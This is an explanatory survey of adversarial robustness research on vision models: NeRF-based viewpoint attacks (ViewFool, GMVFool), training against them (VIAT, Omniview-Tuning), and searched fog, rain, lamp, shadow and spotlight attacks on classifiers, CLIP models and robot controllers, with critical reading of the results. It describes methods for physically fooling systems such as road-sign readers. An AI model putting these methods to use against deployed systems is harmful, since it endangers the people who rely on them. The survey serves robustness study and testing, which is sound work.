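All of these results come from rendered images, and a model might fail on a render because it looks artificial. Alcorn and colleagues tested this by copying the poses of objects in real photographs. Across 56 pairs of a photograph and a matching render, Inception-v3 gave both the same label 71.43% of the time. They also collected 150 photographs that the model misclassified. Where the photograph showed an unusual pose, the model also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders, but this agreement is weak evidence because it misclassified about 97% of random poses anyway. For their most direct evidence, they filmed a real phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and found frames that the model misclassified with high confidence.

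Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car, with people of matching build and a doll for the baby, which took up to six hours. One of the systems in the study, a prototype from BMW, answered the same questions about each render and its real counterpart. In 89% of cases, its answers were right for both or wrong for both. That is encouraging for a quick test at the design stage, but the figure includes the many easy questions that the system answered correctly both times. The share of rendered failures that recurred in the real car would better measure whether the search finds real problems, and it could be much lower than 89%.

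A search over rendered objects can find poses that cause failures, but it cannot estimate how often real cameras capture them. Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was only 5.2% lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with the 29.5% drop on rendered rotations. They suggest that walking around an object still does not capture all the unusual angles that a renderer can produce. Galella and colleagues likewise state that their benchmark compares models under controlled changes and does not measure absolute robustness in deployment. Alcorn and colleagues cite the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla into a white lorry as a reason to study unfamiliar views, but estimating how often drivers will encounter such views requires records of the poses, distances and lighting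 that cameras capture in use. Testers can then use those records to weight the rendered failures.

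## Adversarial viewpoints of reconstructed objects, and training against them

Testers rarely have a mesh of the particular bus or chair that a camera will see, but they can easily photograph it. A neural radiance field (NeRF) turns a set of photographs into a model of the object that a program can render from any direction. Testers can use these models to search for adversarial viewpoints of real objects, and to generate training images of far more objects than the 30 that Alcorn and colleagues bought.

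### How a neural radiance field works

A NeRF is a neural network that stores a single object or scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. The density is close to zero in empty air and high at a solid surface. The colour can vary with viewing direction because a shiny surface looks different from different sides.

To draw a picture, a program sends a ray from the camera through each pixel and queries the network at a series of points along it. The pixel's colour C is a weighted sum of the colours at those points:

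C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, where αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢ δᵢ) and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ and τᵢ are the colour and density at point i, and δᵢ is the distance to the next point. αᵢ is the share of light that point i blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past all the points in front of it. Suppose the first point on a ray is grey and blocks 20% of the light, and the second is yellow and blocks 90%. The pixel is then 20% grey and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% yellow, and the remaining 8% comes from whatever lies behind.

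Training requires photographs with known camera positions, which another program can estimate from the photographs. The training program renders the same views and adjusts the network to bring the rendered pixels as close as possible to the photographed ones. Because one network has to reproduce every photograph, it learns roughly the right three-dimensional shape and can produce views that nobody photographed. Those views are least reliable from directions that the photographs don't cover.

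### ViewFool: searching for a region of bad views

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) used NeRFs to find viewpoints that make a classifier err. Six numbers set the camera's position and orientation. Three are angles, which move the camera around the object through a full circle, raise or lower it by up to 70° from a level view, and tilt the picture by up to 30° either way. The other three shift the camera from a starting distance of four units, by up to one unit along one axis and half a unit along the other two. The researchers chose these bounds to keep the object recognisable to people.

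ViewFool searches for a distribution p of bad views instead of a single one. It maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p), with v drawn from p

The first term is the classifier's average loss over views v from the distribution. The second is the entropy H(p) = −E[log p(v)], which increases as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single view with the highest loss, because the average loss cannot exceed the maximum.

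Dong and colleagues have several reasons for seeking a distribution of adversarial viewpoints rather than a single one. Nobody can hold a real camera at exactly the computed position, so the classifier needs to fail at neighbouring viewpoints as well. A NeRF's rendering differs slightly from the real object, and a rendering flaw that fools the classifier from one angle is unlikely to do so from many. A wider distribution also reveals more of the model's weak regions, and the entropy term that widens it helps the search escape poor local maxima.

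To keep every view within the bounds, ViewFool draws a vector u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each parameter, and sets v = a·tanh(u) + b. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the constants a and b scale and shift that range to fit the bounds.

The program could in principle calculate exact gradients through the NeRF, but a single picture of 400 × 400 pixels would need more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore estimates the gradients from the classifier's answers alone:

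1. Draw 50 random vectors ε from a standard bell curve and turn each into a view, using u = μ + σε.
2. Render the 50 views and record the classifier's loss L on each.
3. Average L·σε over the draws to get the direction in which to move the mean. Draws with a high loss pull the mean towards themselves.
4. Average L·σ(ε² − 1)/2 to get the change in spread. High losses far from the mean widen the distribution, and high losses close to it narrow the distribution.
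5. Add the gradient of the entropy term, which has a formula, then update μ and σ. Repeat for 100 rounds.

This requires 5,000 renders per object and only black-box access to the model's output scores. On one graphics card of the time, training the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object, and the search took another 4.5 hours.

### Do the bad views work on real objects?

Dong and colleagues first tested 100 objects for which they had realistic meshes, so that they could compare the NeRF's picture with a direct render from the same viewpoint. With the entropy term, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the objects in the NeRF's picture at the centre of the distribution, and 91% in the direct render. Without it, the figures were 96% and 87%. The benefit was clearer for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the term reduced the drop between the NeRF's picture and the direct render from 14 points to 4.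 These rates include objects that the model also misclassifies from ordinary angles. ResNet-50 correctly classified about 81% of the images used to build the NeRFs, so some of its errors would have occurred without the search.

ResNet-50 failed on 96% of the objects over the full range of viewpoints, and on 79% when the researchers allowed only a quarter of the range for each angle and no shifts. Most of these failures therefore don't require upside-down or overhead views, although 45° to either side is still a wide range for a camera that reads road signs, for example.

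For the physical test, the researchers photographed eight objects with a phone, built a NeRF of each, and searched for adversarial viewpoints. They then filmed each object from around the computed viewpoint and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of four objects (a warplane, a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe), and 81% to 99% of the frames of a second warplane, a pineapple and a French loaf. It misclassified no frames of an orange, which looks much the same from every side, like the footballs in the search by Alcorn and colleagues.

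This shows that failures on real objects can cluster as strongly as they do in renderings. ResNet-50 failed for nearly the whole video as a hand-held camera moved around the computed viewpoint. However, the researchers did not report how often it fails on frames filmed from randomly chosen angles, so the experiment lacks a control. Most of the objects also stood on white paper, though the search worked on four other objects without it, including a street sign and a traffic light.

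EfficientNet-B0 misclassified 82.6% of the views found against ResNet-50, and Swin-B, a vision transformer, misclassified 59.6%. In a later test by much the same team, their error rates on random views were 79.2% and 19.9%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the objects may differ between the two tests, but it suggests that transfer was substantial for Swin-B and negligible for EfficientNet-B0, which misclassifies most random views anyway.

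Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 of these views in a benchmark called ImageNet-V and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Models trained to resist pixel changes, or trained on artificially corrupted images, did poorly.

### GMVFool, and what directed search adds

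An object can have several separate regions of bad views, and a bell curve with one peak covers only one of them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced GMVFool, which replaces the single curve with a weighted mixture of K bell curves, each with its own mean and spread. The search adjusts the weights and updates each curve using the views drawn from it. Search time fell from eight hours to three minutes per object, and most of that drop probably came from using Instant-NGP, a much faster version of NeRF.

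The next table gives the share of misclassified views. The first row is for views drawn at random within the bounds, and each other row is for views drawn from the distribution that one search found.

| Views | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.12% | 79.18% | 32.25% | 19.88% |
| ViewFool | 91.50% | 95.64% | 80.37% | 73.85% |
| GMVFool, one curve | 92.13% | 95.78% | 80.61% | 74.02% |
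| GMVFool, five curves | 91.56% | 95.62% | 78.91% | 70.16% |

Directed search raised the error rate by 27 points on ResNet-50 and 54 points on Swin-B. It raises the error rate most for models that rarely fail, as in the car-cabin tests by Sorokin and Friedl. The five-curve version raised the error rate by at most a few points less and covered a much wider range of views, with an entropy of −0.69 instead of −10.14 on ResNet-50.

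Ruan and colleagues label the first row "random search", but it averages over random views, so it measures random testing rather than worst-of-k. The difference is large. With Swin-B, ten random views per object could find a failure on up to 89% of objects, depending on how evenly the model's failures are spread across them. ViewFool uses 5,000 renders per object, and that many random views would have a 99% chance of finding an error on any object where one view in a thousand fails.

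Directed search therefore adds a region in which most views fail, but the table doesn't show that it finds errors on objects where random search finds none. An attacker who can't precisely control the placement of an object or camera needs such a region. The region is also useful for training, because a program can draw many different failing views from it after a single search.

### VIAT: training against the search

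Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), from the same paper, is a contest between the search and the classifier:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(Rᵢ(v)), yᵢ)] + λ H(pᵢ) }

W denotes the classifier's weights, and Rᵢ renders object i. GMVFool performs the inner maximisation by finding, for each object, a distribution pᵢ of views on which the classifier's loss is high. The outer minimisation adjusts W to reduce the loss on views drawn from those distributions. As the classifier improves, the old views no longer fool it, and GMVFool has to find new ones.

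Running a full search for adversarial viewpoints on every object at every step would take too long. VIAT searches all the objects once at the start, then updates only one randomly chosen object per class in each pass through the training data. Half the time, it draws an object's views from the distribution of another object in the same class. This keeps the training views varied, and it works because similar objects are vulnerable from similar viewpoints (plots for several sofas show nearly the same vulnerable regions). Each batch also contains 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs for every adversarial view, so that the classifier stays accurate on ordinary images.

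For this training, the researchers built IM3D, a set of 1,000 realistic meshes of objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. The table shows accuracy on the views GMVFool found.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 8.98% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from common viewpoints | 19.30% | 46.48% |
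| Plus renders from random viewpoints | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 58.75% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 59.61% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed. Alcorn and colleagues had found that retraining on one mesh per class hardly helped with new objects. The network evidently learns much more about a class from nine meshes, and random renders alone nearly quadruple ResNet-50's accuracy. Retraining by Madan and colleagues failed, but their added examples came from a distribution that the training data already covered, whereas most of VIAT's views are of a kind that ImageNet lacks.

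### The small gain on photographs

The improvement almost disappears on real photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in deliberately varied positions, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.92% to 37.39%, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 50.6 on the rendered views. The table below includes results on other collections, and its last column gives the share of the standard model's errors that VIAT removed.

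| Test images | Standard | Random renders added | VIAT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMVFool views of new meshes | 8.98% | 33.52% | 59.61% | 56% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% | 20% |
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% | 15% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 4% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% | 2% |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% | 1% |

One explanation is that photographs seldom show the views where VIAT helps. VIAT removed a fifth of the errors on MIRO, which covers every direction around its objects, but hardly any on CO3D and OOWL, which cover a narrower range. This fits Abbas and Deny's finding that people who walk around an object with a camera still miss many unusual angles.

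Many errors on ObjectNet must also come from causes other than viewpoint, such as cluttered backgrounds or an unfamiliar model of toaster, and viewpoint training will not remove those errors.

A less welcome explanation is that the network has partly learned what IM3D's renders look like, as the ImageNet-V result suggests. Those images are also renders from bad viewpoints, but they were fixed in advance, so they should be easier to classify than views found by a search against the classifier. Yet VIAT removed only 15% of the errors on them, compared with 56% on new meshes from IM3D. If VIAT had taught ResNet-50 to recognise objects in general from any side, the two figures should be closer.

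The two test sets contain different objects, so this isn't conclusive. A stronger test would photograph new objects from the viewpoints that a search selects and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after VIAT. Ruan and colleagues show a few successful examples of this sort. They also report accuracy on Objectron, a set of videos of real objects, where accuracy on five types of object rose by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Until someone runs the stronger test, an operator who trains with VIAT should expect a gain of a point or two on everyday images.

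### A benchmark that favours its own defence

ImageNet-V+ is a larger successor to ImageNet-V, with 100,000 adversarial views of the 1,000 objects in IM3D. The best of 40 classifiers with standard training reached 29.37% accuracy on it. With VIAT training, ViT-B/16 reached 75.49%, and Swin-B later reached 79.25%.

These scores are not comparable with the others. VIAT trains on 90% of IM3D's objects, and GMVFool generated both the training views and the benchmark's views, so the winning models had already seen most of the benchmark's objects from similar angles. The other 40 classifiers had not trained on these objects or on GMVFool's views. This training does not guarantee a high score, since ResNet-50 trained with VIAT reached only 31.28%, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to performance on new objects. A fair comparison would use only the 100 held-out objects, or a collection from a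 different source.

Models that match images with text did better than standard classifiers that had not received this training. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the extended journal version, reports accuracy on adversarial viewpoints of 48.49% for the largest CLIP model tested and 57.92% for the largest version of BLIP-2, which also produces text. The same BLIP-2 model scored 83.76% on IM3D's regular views.

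### Certified viewpoint robustness

Because a search that finds no error doesn't prove that there is none, the journal version adds ViewRS, which guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of a viewpoint. ViewRS adapts randomised smoothing, which was first developed for pixel changes. To classify a view v, the smoothed classifier renders many views v + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and gives the most common answer.

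Let p be the probability of that answer under the noise. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier must give the same answer for every viewpoint within a distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function that also appears in the calculation by Ford and colleagues. A small shift of the viewpoint only slightly changes which noisy views the classifier samples, so it can't overturn a large majority. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, for example, r is about 0.13.

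The unit of distance is half of each parameter's allowed range. A radius of 0.1 allows a change of 18° around the object, 7° in height or 3° in tilt if nothing else changes. If all six parameters change by equal shares of their ranges, each can change by only 1/√6, or about 41%, as much as it could alone, which is about 7° around the object.

| Model | Average radius, standard | Average radius, VIAT | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, VIAT |
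|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 41% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 78% | 94% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 85% | 90% |

Ruan and colleagues estimated p from 1,000 renders per object and allowed a 0.1% chance that the estimate is wrong. Even if the model classifies all 1,000 renders the same way, this procedure can't certify a radius above about 0.25, which may partly explain why the best models improved so little.

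The guarantee is much narrower than the search, covering only the neighbourhood of a single natural viewpoint 25° above level. It also applies to the NeRF's pictures, not to the physical object. Most importantly, the smoothed classifier needs many pictures of the object from slightly different positions. A car that sees a lorry for the first time has no NeRF of it, so it can't run this classifier. ViewRS is useful for comparing models before deployment, but it doesn't certify a deployed system's answers on single images.

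### Omniview-Tuning: many objects, little searching

VIAT is too slow for large models. Training ResNet-50 with it on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics card, according to *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The method in that paper improves CLIP and similar models without rendering during training. The researchers first assembled 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects from rendered meshes (including IM3D) and videos of real objects.

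CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content should have similar embeddings. For each object, Omniview-Tuning calculates a central embedding and finds the five views whose embeddings are farthest from it. Training then moves those embeddings towards the centre, while a second loss keeps images matched to their captions. This is still a min-max problem, but the maximisation only picks from existing images. Training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, 6.6 million of the 151 million in the smallest model.

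The results follow the same pattern as VIAT's. The smallest OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, improved from 37.1% to 59.5% on ImageNet-V+, which again shares objects with the training set. On OOD-CV-Pose, a set of real photographs with unusual poses, it improved from 46.9% to 52.8%, a more useful gain than VIAT's on ObjectNet, perhaps because the training set has many more objects and includes real video. But the largest MetaCLIP model, which started out stronger, gained nine points on ImageNet-V+ and lost about two on OOD-CV-Pose.

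The training also reduced accuracy on some other tests. The smallest OpenCLIP model lost about eleven points on both CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects), while the largest lost 4.5 and 3.2 points. The paper's claim that the original performance was preserved fits the averages and the larger models better than it fits individual tests.

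Ruan and colleagues tested how much their method gains from choosing outlier views. When they picked the five views at random instead, average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests was 51.5%, compared with 52.6% for the full method and 42.8% before any tuning. Almost 90% of the improvement therefore came from training on many views of many objects. With a fixed budget, collecting more objects looks more useful than a more elaborate search for their worst angles, unless the system has to withstand an attacker who runs such a search.

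### Adversarial 3D changes against vision-language models

A NeRF needs dozens of photographs of each object. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu et al., 2024) describes a method, AdvDreamer, that needs only one. It cuts the main object out of the photograph and uses an image generator to fill in the background behind it. A second network, trained on many objects, estimates the object's full 3D shape. AdvDreamer then rotates, shifts or resizes the object and blends it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

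The search uses CMA-ES, the same evolution strategy as CMA-Search, to vary six numbers: three for rotation, two for position and one for size. Its loss increases as the image's embedding moves away from the correct description and towards wrong ones. Computing this loss requires an image encoder and a text encoder but not the full vision-language model, so the researchers can optimise an image once and then try it on many models, including commercial ones.

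A single photograph doesn't show the back of an object, so the program has to invent it, and a search for high loss will favour badly invented shapes. Ruan and colleagues found that this produced distorted objects and physically impossible scenes. They added a network that scores how realistic and plausible each image is, and the search has to keep that score high. They trained the network on 120,000 generated images, with scores from GPT-4o that volunteers checked and corrected. The score makes invalid examples less likely, but a realistic picture of the wrong object could still pass, so this test depends more on human checks than one that uses a mesh or a NeRF.

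OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 lost between 65% and 80% of their recognition performance on the resulting images. GPT-4o lost almost half of its performance in describing images and answering questions about them. The researchers also reproduced some of the scenes with physical objects, and these still caused errors.

Tests from 2026 cover models newer than GPT-4o, but they measure spatial reasoning instead of searching for views that cause misclassification. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) requires models to combine several views of a scene. On its real-world task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.7%, up from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Where to Look* (2026), models had to move a camera to a given viewpoint. The best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, succeeded in 12.0% of the tasks, while people succeeded in 93.0% of a smaller set. In *E3VS-Bench* (2026), models had to move to a suitable viewpoint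 in a reconstructed scene to answer questions about it. GPT 5.1 scored only slightly above a baseline that moved at random, and Gemini 3.0 Flash did far better but still scored well below people.

Poor results on such tasks don't imply poor recognition. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much older model, did nearly as well as people on the rotated objects in the test by Ollikka and colleagues. Someone would have to run a search like AdvDreamer's on current models to learn whether they still have regions of bad views, and how large those regions are.

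## Searches over weather and light

Weather and light can make a model fail on an object photographed from an ordinary angle. Some researchers use a program to add rain, fog or lamplight to existing photographs, which lets a search try thousands of conditions. Others cast light or shadow on real objects and film them. This takes longer, but the images capture how a real camera responds to the light.

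### Fog as a single number

In fog, only part of the light from an object reaches the camera, because water droplets scatter the rest. The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The standard formula combines the two effects at every pixel x:

I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

J is the clear image, I is the foggy one, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. t is the share of light that reaches the camera, and the scattering coefficient β determines how fast t falls with distance. If β is 0.03 per metre, a camera receives 41% of the light from a pedestrian 30 metres away and 5% from one 100 metres away. Given the distances, a program can add fog of any density to a clear photograph by changing only β.

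*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presented an early attack based on this formula, adding haze that made image classifiers err. The formula needs less information for satellite images, because all of the ground is at nearly the same distance from the camera. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) describes the cloud and haze over a satellite image with five parameters: overall severity, cloud opacity, haze strength, cloud-edge softness, and a random seed for cloud texture.

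An attack can also search over many more parameters while keeping the look of fog. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with fog made from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics. They use the classifier's gradient to reshape the fog mask, which has as many numbers as the image. On two satellite image datasets, the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker chose 97.67% and 99.93% of the time.

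Such figures are weak evidence about real fog. Ford and colleagues' calculation shows that a search that can adjust thousands of numbers may find an error close to an image even if the model rarely errs under random changes. Zhuang and colleagues blur the mask to keep the fog smooth, which restricts the search somewhat, but the mask still has far more than five parameters.

### Fixed corruptions and searched weather

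The best-known weather test, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, frost and changes in brightness, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. It places snowflakes at random, for example, without searching for the patterns that fool a model, and it tests every model on the same images. The scores are therefore easy to compare, but they measure average error and can miss a rare pattern of snow that causes a model to fail.

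*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) applies the same plan to cameras that detect drones. It uses the scattering formula to add fog at ten fixed densities. Because only density varies, a search would find little that these ten values miss. By contrast, a grid over three lamps with four numbers each would need 5¹² (about 244 million) images, even with only five values per number.

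Searches over weather and lighting conditions usually use evolution strategies or genetic algorithms because these need no gradients. Gradients are hard to use when a slight movement of a raindrop abruptly switches some pixels from dry to wet, and some image generators provide no usable gradient at all.

### A rain attack in two stages

In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for rain that makes vision-language models err. They ran the search against four versions of CLIP, which compares an image's embedding with the embedding of each possible label and chooses the most similar label. CLIP errs when the margin, which is the similarity to the correct label minus the highest similarity to any wrong label, falls below zero.

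The first stage lays a fixed picture of rain, R, over the photograph I, and varies only the weight w of the mixture:

I₁ = (1 − w) I + w R, with w between 0.02 and 0.7

The search looks for a weight, w, that lowers the margin. It adds a penalty if w moves far from a reference value, or if the image changes greatly as measured by VGG, an older network used here as a rough substitute for human perception. At the upper limit of w = 0.7, the photograph would keep only 30% of its contrast, though the penalties discourage such extremes.

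The second stage keeps the weight from the first and varies the rain itself, together with the light. Six numbers describe the raindrops: brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur. The program draws drops at several scales and adds the layers together. It also places several lamps in the image, each with a position, a strength and a reach, and multiplies the brightness of every pixel by

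G = 0.5 L + 0.5

where L is the sum of the lamps' contributions at that pixel. Far from any lamp L is close to zero, so the pixel loses half its brightness. The result is a dim scene with bright patches.

CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Madan and colleagues used for cameras, then searches over all these numbers at once. It looks for values that make a wrong label score higher than the correct one by a set amount. The search objective also adds penalties when the image loses its structure, its overall brightness drifts, or a lamp becomes too strong.

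### Lamps without rain

The lamps in the rain attack resemble those of an earlier method, the illumination transformation attack. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes each lamp with four numbers, two for its position in the image, one for its intensity I and one for its radius r, so three lamps take twelve numbers. Each lamp contributes I exp(−s²/2r²) at a distance s from its centre, so its brightness falls off in a bell curve.

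Liu and colleagues pass the pattern of spots to IC-Light, an image generator that redraws a photograph under new lighting. IC-Light has learned roughly how light falls on surfaces, whereas multiplying pixels by the pattern would brighten a round object and the flat wall behind it in the same way. CMA-ES tries 20 patterns per round for up to 200 rounds, which means as many as 4,000 redrawn images per photograph. Its loss penalizes images that differ too much from the original and lamps that sit too close together.

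### Results on the same photographs

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 300 MS COCO photographs of 30 kinds of object, with 80 possible labels. They compared it with two attacks designed for road signs. The attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) darkens a triangle on the sign, and the one in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) brightens a circle.

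Hu and colleagues used the same photographs and models for their rain. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used them in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, where they searched for a small coloured triangle of light. The table gives the share of photographs that each version of CLIP labelled correctly.

| Condition | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 |
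|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Circle of light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Triangular shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Three lamps, random | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Three lamps, searched | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Rain and lamps, searched | 35% | 42% | 58% | 54% |
| Coloured triangle, searched | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

The rain lowered accuracy by 39 to 62 percentage points. On OpenAI CLIP, it lowered accuracy by three points less than the lamps alone, but with 300 photographs that difference could easily be due to chance.

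Comparing the rows for random and searched lamps shows how much the search adds. OpenCLIP lost 26 points with random lamps, about half of the 51 it lost with searched ones. The share was also about half for MetaCLIP, and ranged from 36% to 62% across the four models. There is no row for random rain, so the rain attack's figures combine the harm any heavy rain would do with the harm added by choosing the worst rain.

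The coloured triangle did the most damage, although it is small and half transparent. Zhao and colleagues fit it inside a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so it covers at most about 5% of a square image. Its search was larger than the one for the lamps, with up to 50 × 200 = 10,000 images per photograph, which may explain some of its lead over them.

Hu and colleagues then used their rainy images to test six vision-language models on captioning and question answering. The share of correct answers fell by 27 to 33 percentage points. LLaVA-1.6, for example, dropped from 64% to 37%. Caption scores fell by 22 to 34 points.

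These results are limited evidence of transfer because all six models take their image encoder from one of two CLIP versions that the search had attacked. Only the language part of each model was new to the attack. The caption scores also penalize reasonable caution. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave points for a confident tone as well as for accuracy and agreement with human captions, so a model that wrote "perhaps a bus" in heavy rain would lose points. All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

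### Raindrops and light taken apart

To measure how much each part contributed, Hu and colleagues repeated the search without the raindrops and then without the lamps. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| What the search varied | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps only | 12 | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| Raindrops only | 36 | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Both | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |

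Raindrops did more harm than lamps on every model. On OpenCLIP, the two together caused a loss of 62 points, more than the 48-point sum of their separate losses, so each seems to make the other worse. On the other three models, the combined loss was smaller than the sum. Testing rain and darkness separately could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a rainy evening on one model but not on another.

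In Hu and colleagues' results, the lighting mattered most for OpenCLIP, the smallest of the four models, although they write that it matters mainly for larger ones. Removing the lamps reduced the damage by 26 points on OpenCLIP and by only 9 to 12 points on the others.

Against MetaCLIP, the first stage alone succeeded on at most 12.7% of images, while the two stages together reached 57.7%. Hu and colleagues argue that the first stage gives the second a better starting point. Running the second stage alone, with the same number of images, would test this.

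Without raindrops, the lamps lowered OpenCLIP's score by only 12 points, whereas the lamps in the earlier attack by Liu and colleagues lowered it by 51. Both methods use bell-shaped spots, so the large difference suggests that much of the earlier attack's effect comes from IC-Light, which redraws the whole photograph and may alter the object as well as its lighting. The two searches also had different penalties, which may explain some of the difference. A simple control would be to let IC-Light redraw each photograph under its original lighting and count the errors.

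### A spotlight on a robot

Lighting can also disrupt models that control robots. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The search covered six parameters of a spotlight over the workspace: three for colour and one each for intensity, height and beam width. It used Bayesian optimisation to look for a single setting that would make as many tasks as possible fail, with extra weight given to movements that ended far from the intended path.

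In a simulator, the model SmolVLA made 500 attempts at each of three sets of tasks. Under normal light, it succeeded in 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of them. A random spotlight in each attempt reduced these rates to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4%, and a spotlight chosen by search reduced all three to zero. Random spotlights were therefore enough to cause most of the drop, but the search found one fixed spotlight that defeated every attempt, which matters to an attacker who cannot adjust the lamp while the robot works. The random spotlights could be any colour, so these figures do not describe ordinary changes of lighting in a workshop.

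Training on randomly recoloured images raised success under the searched spotlight to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, close to the figures for normal light, but it also taught the model to ignore colour. When Watanabe and colleagues had a real arm try to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, a model trained this way succeeded at most 48.8% of the time in normal light, about the rate expected from choosing a ball at random. The model trained without recolouring succeeded 78.8% of the time.

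They then varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness in training, but not hue. The new model succeeded in 95.0% of 80 attempts in normal light and 88.8% of 80 under the spotlight. A test of robustness to light should therefore include tasks that depend on colour, or it may favour models that discard colour information they need.

### Shadows and light on real objects

Several teams have run physical tests, including those with the shadow, the circle and the coloured triangle. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) reflected coloured shapes of light onto printed photographs. The table summarises the tests.

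| Test | Setting | Camera | Trials | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, outdoors | One speed-limit sign in sunlight | Moving from far to near | One video of 220 frames | 100% of frames |
| Shadow, indoors | Four speed-limit signs in a dark stairwell, lit by a flashlight | Moving up the stairs | Four videos of 100 frames | 95% to 100% of frames |
| Coloured shapes, sunlight | Six printed photographs | 2 metres away | 48 photographs | 81.25% |
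| Coloured shapes, flashlight | Six printed photographs | 2 metres away | 48 photographs | 87.5% |
| Circle of light, day | Four campus road signs, reflected sunlight | No distance or angle stated | Four signs | All four |
| Circle of light, night | The same four signs, flashlight | No distance or angle stated | Four signs | All four |
| Coloured triangle | Everyday objects, flashlight | Phone fixed on a tripod | Videos of 5 to 7 seconds | No overall rate stated |

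The high success rates come from few trials. The 220 frames in the outdoor shadow test are all of one sign, under one shadow, during one approach. They show that an error can last for a whole approach, but are much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work on other signs.

Zhong and colleagues also drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so their test covers sign classification but not detection.

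Their simulated tests are much larger. The search adjusts the three corners of a triangular shadow, six numbers in all, using particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate shadows moves towards the best ones found so far. It fooled classifiers on 98.23% of test images from LISA, a collection of American road signs, and 90.47% from GTSRB, a German one. Successful searches took an average of about 91 tries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. Even a faint shadow that left 70% of the sign's lightness fooled the LISA classifier on 72.71% of images and the GTSRB classifier on 66.73%.

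For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues searched for shadows that fooled the model on average across copies of the image with altered brightness, perspective, sharpness and shadow strength. ViewFool similarly searches for a region of bad views instead of a single one.

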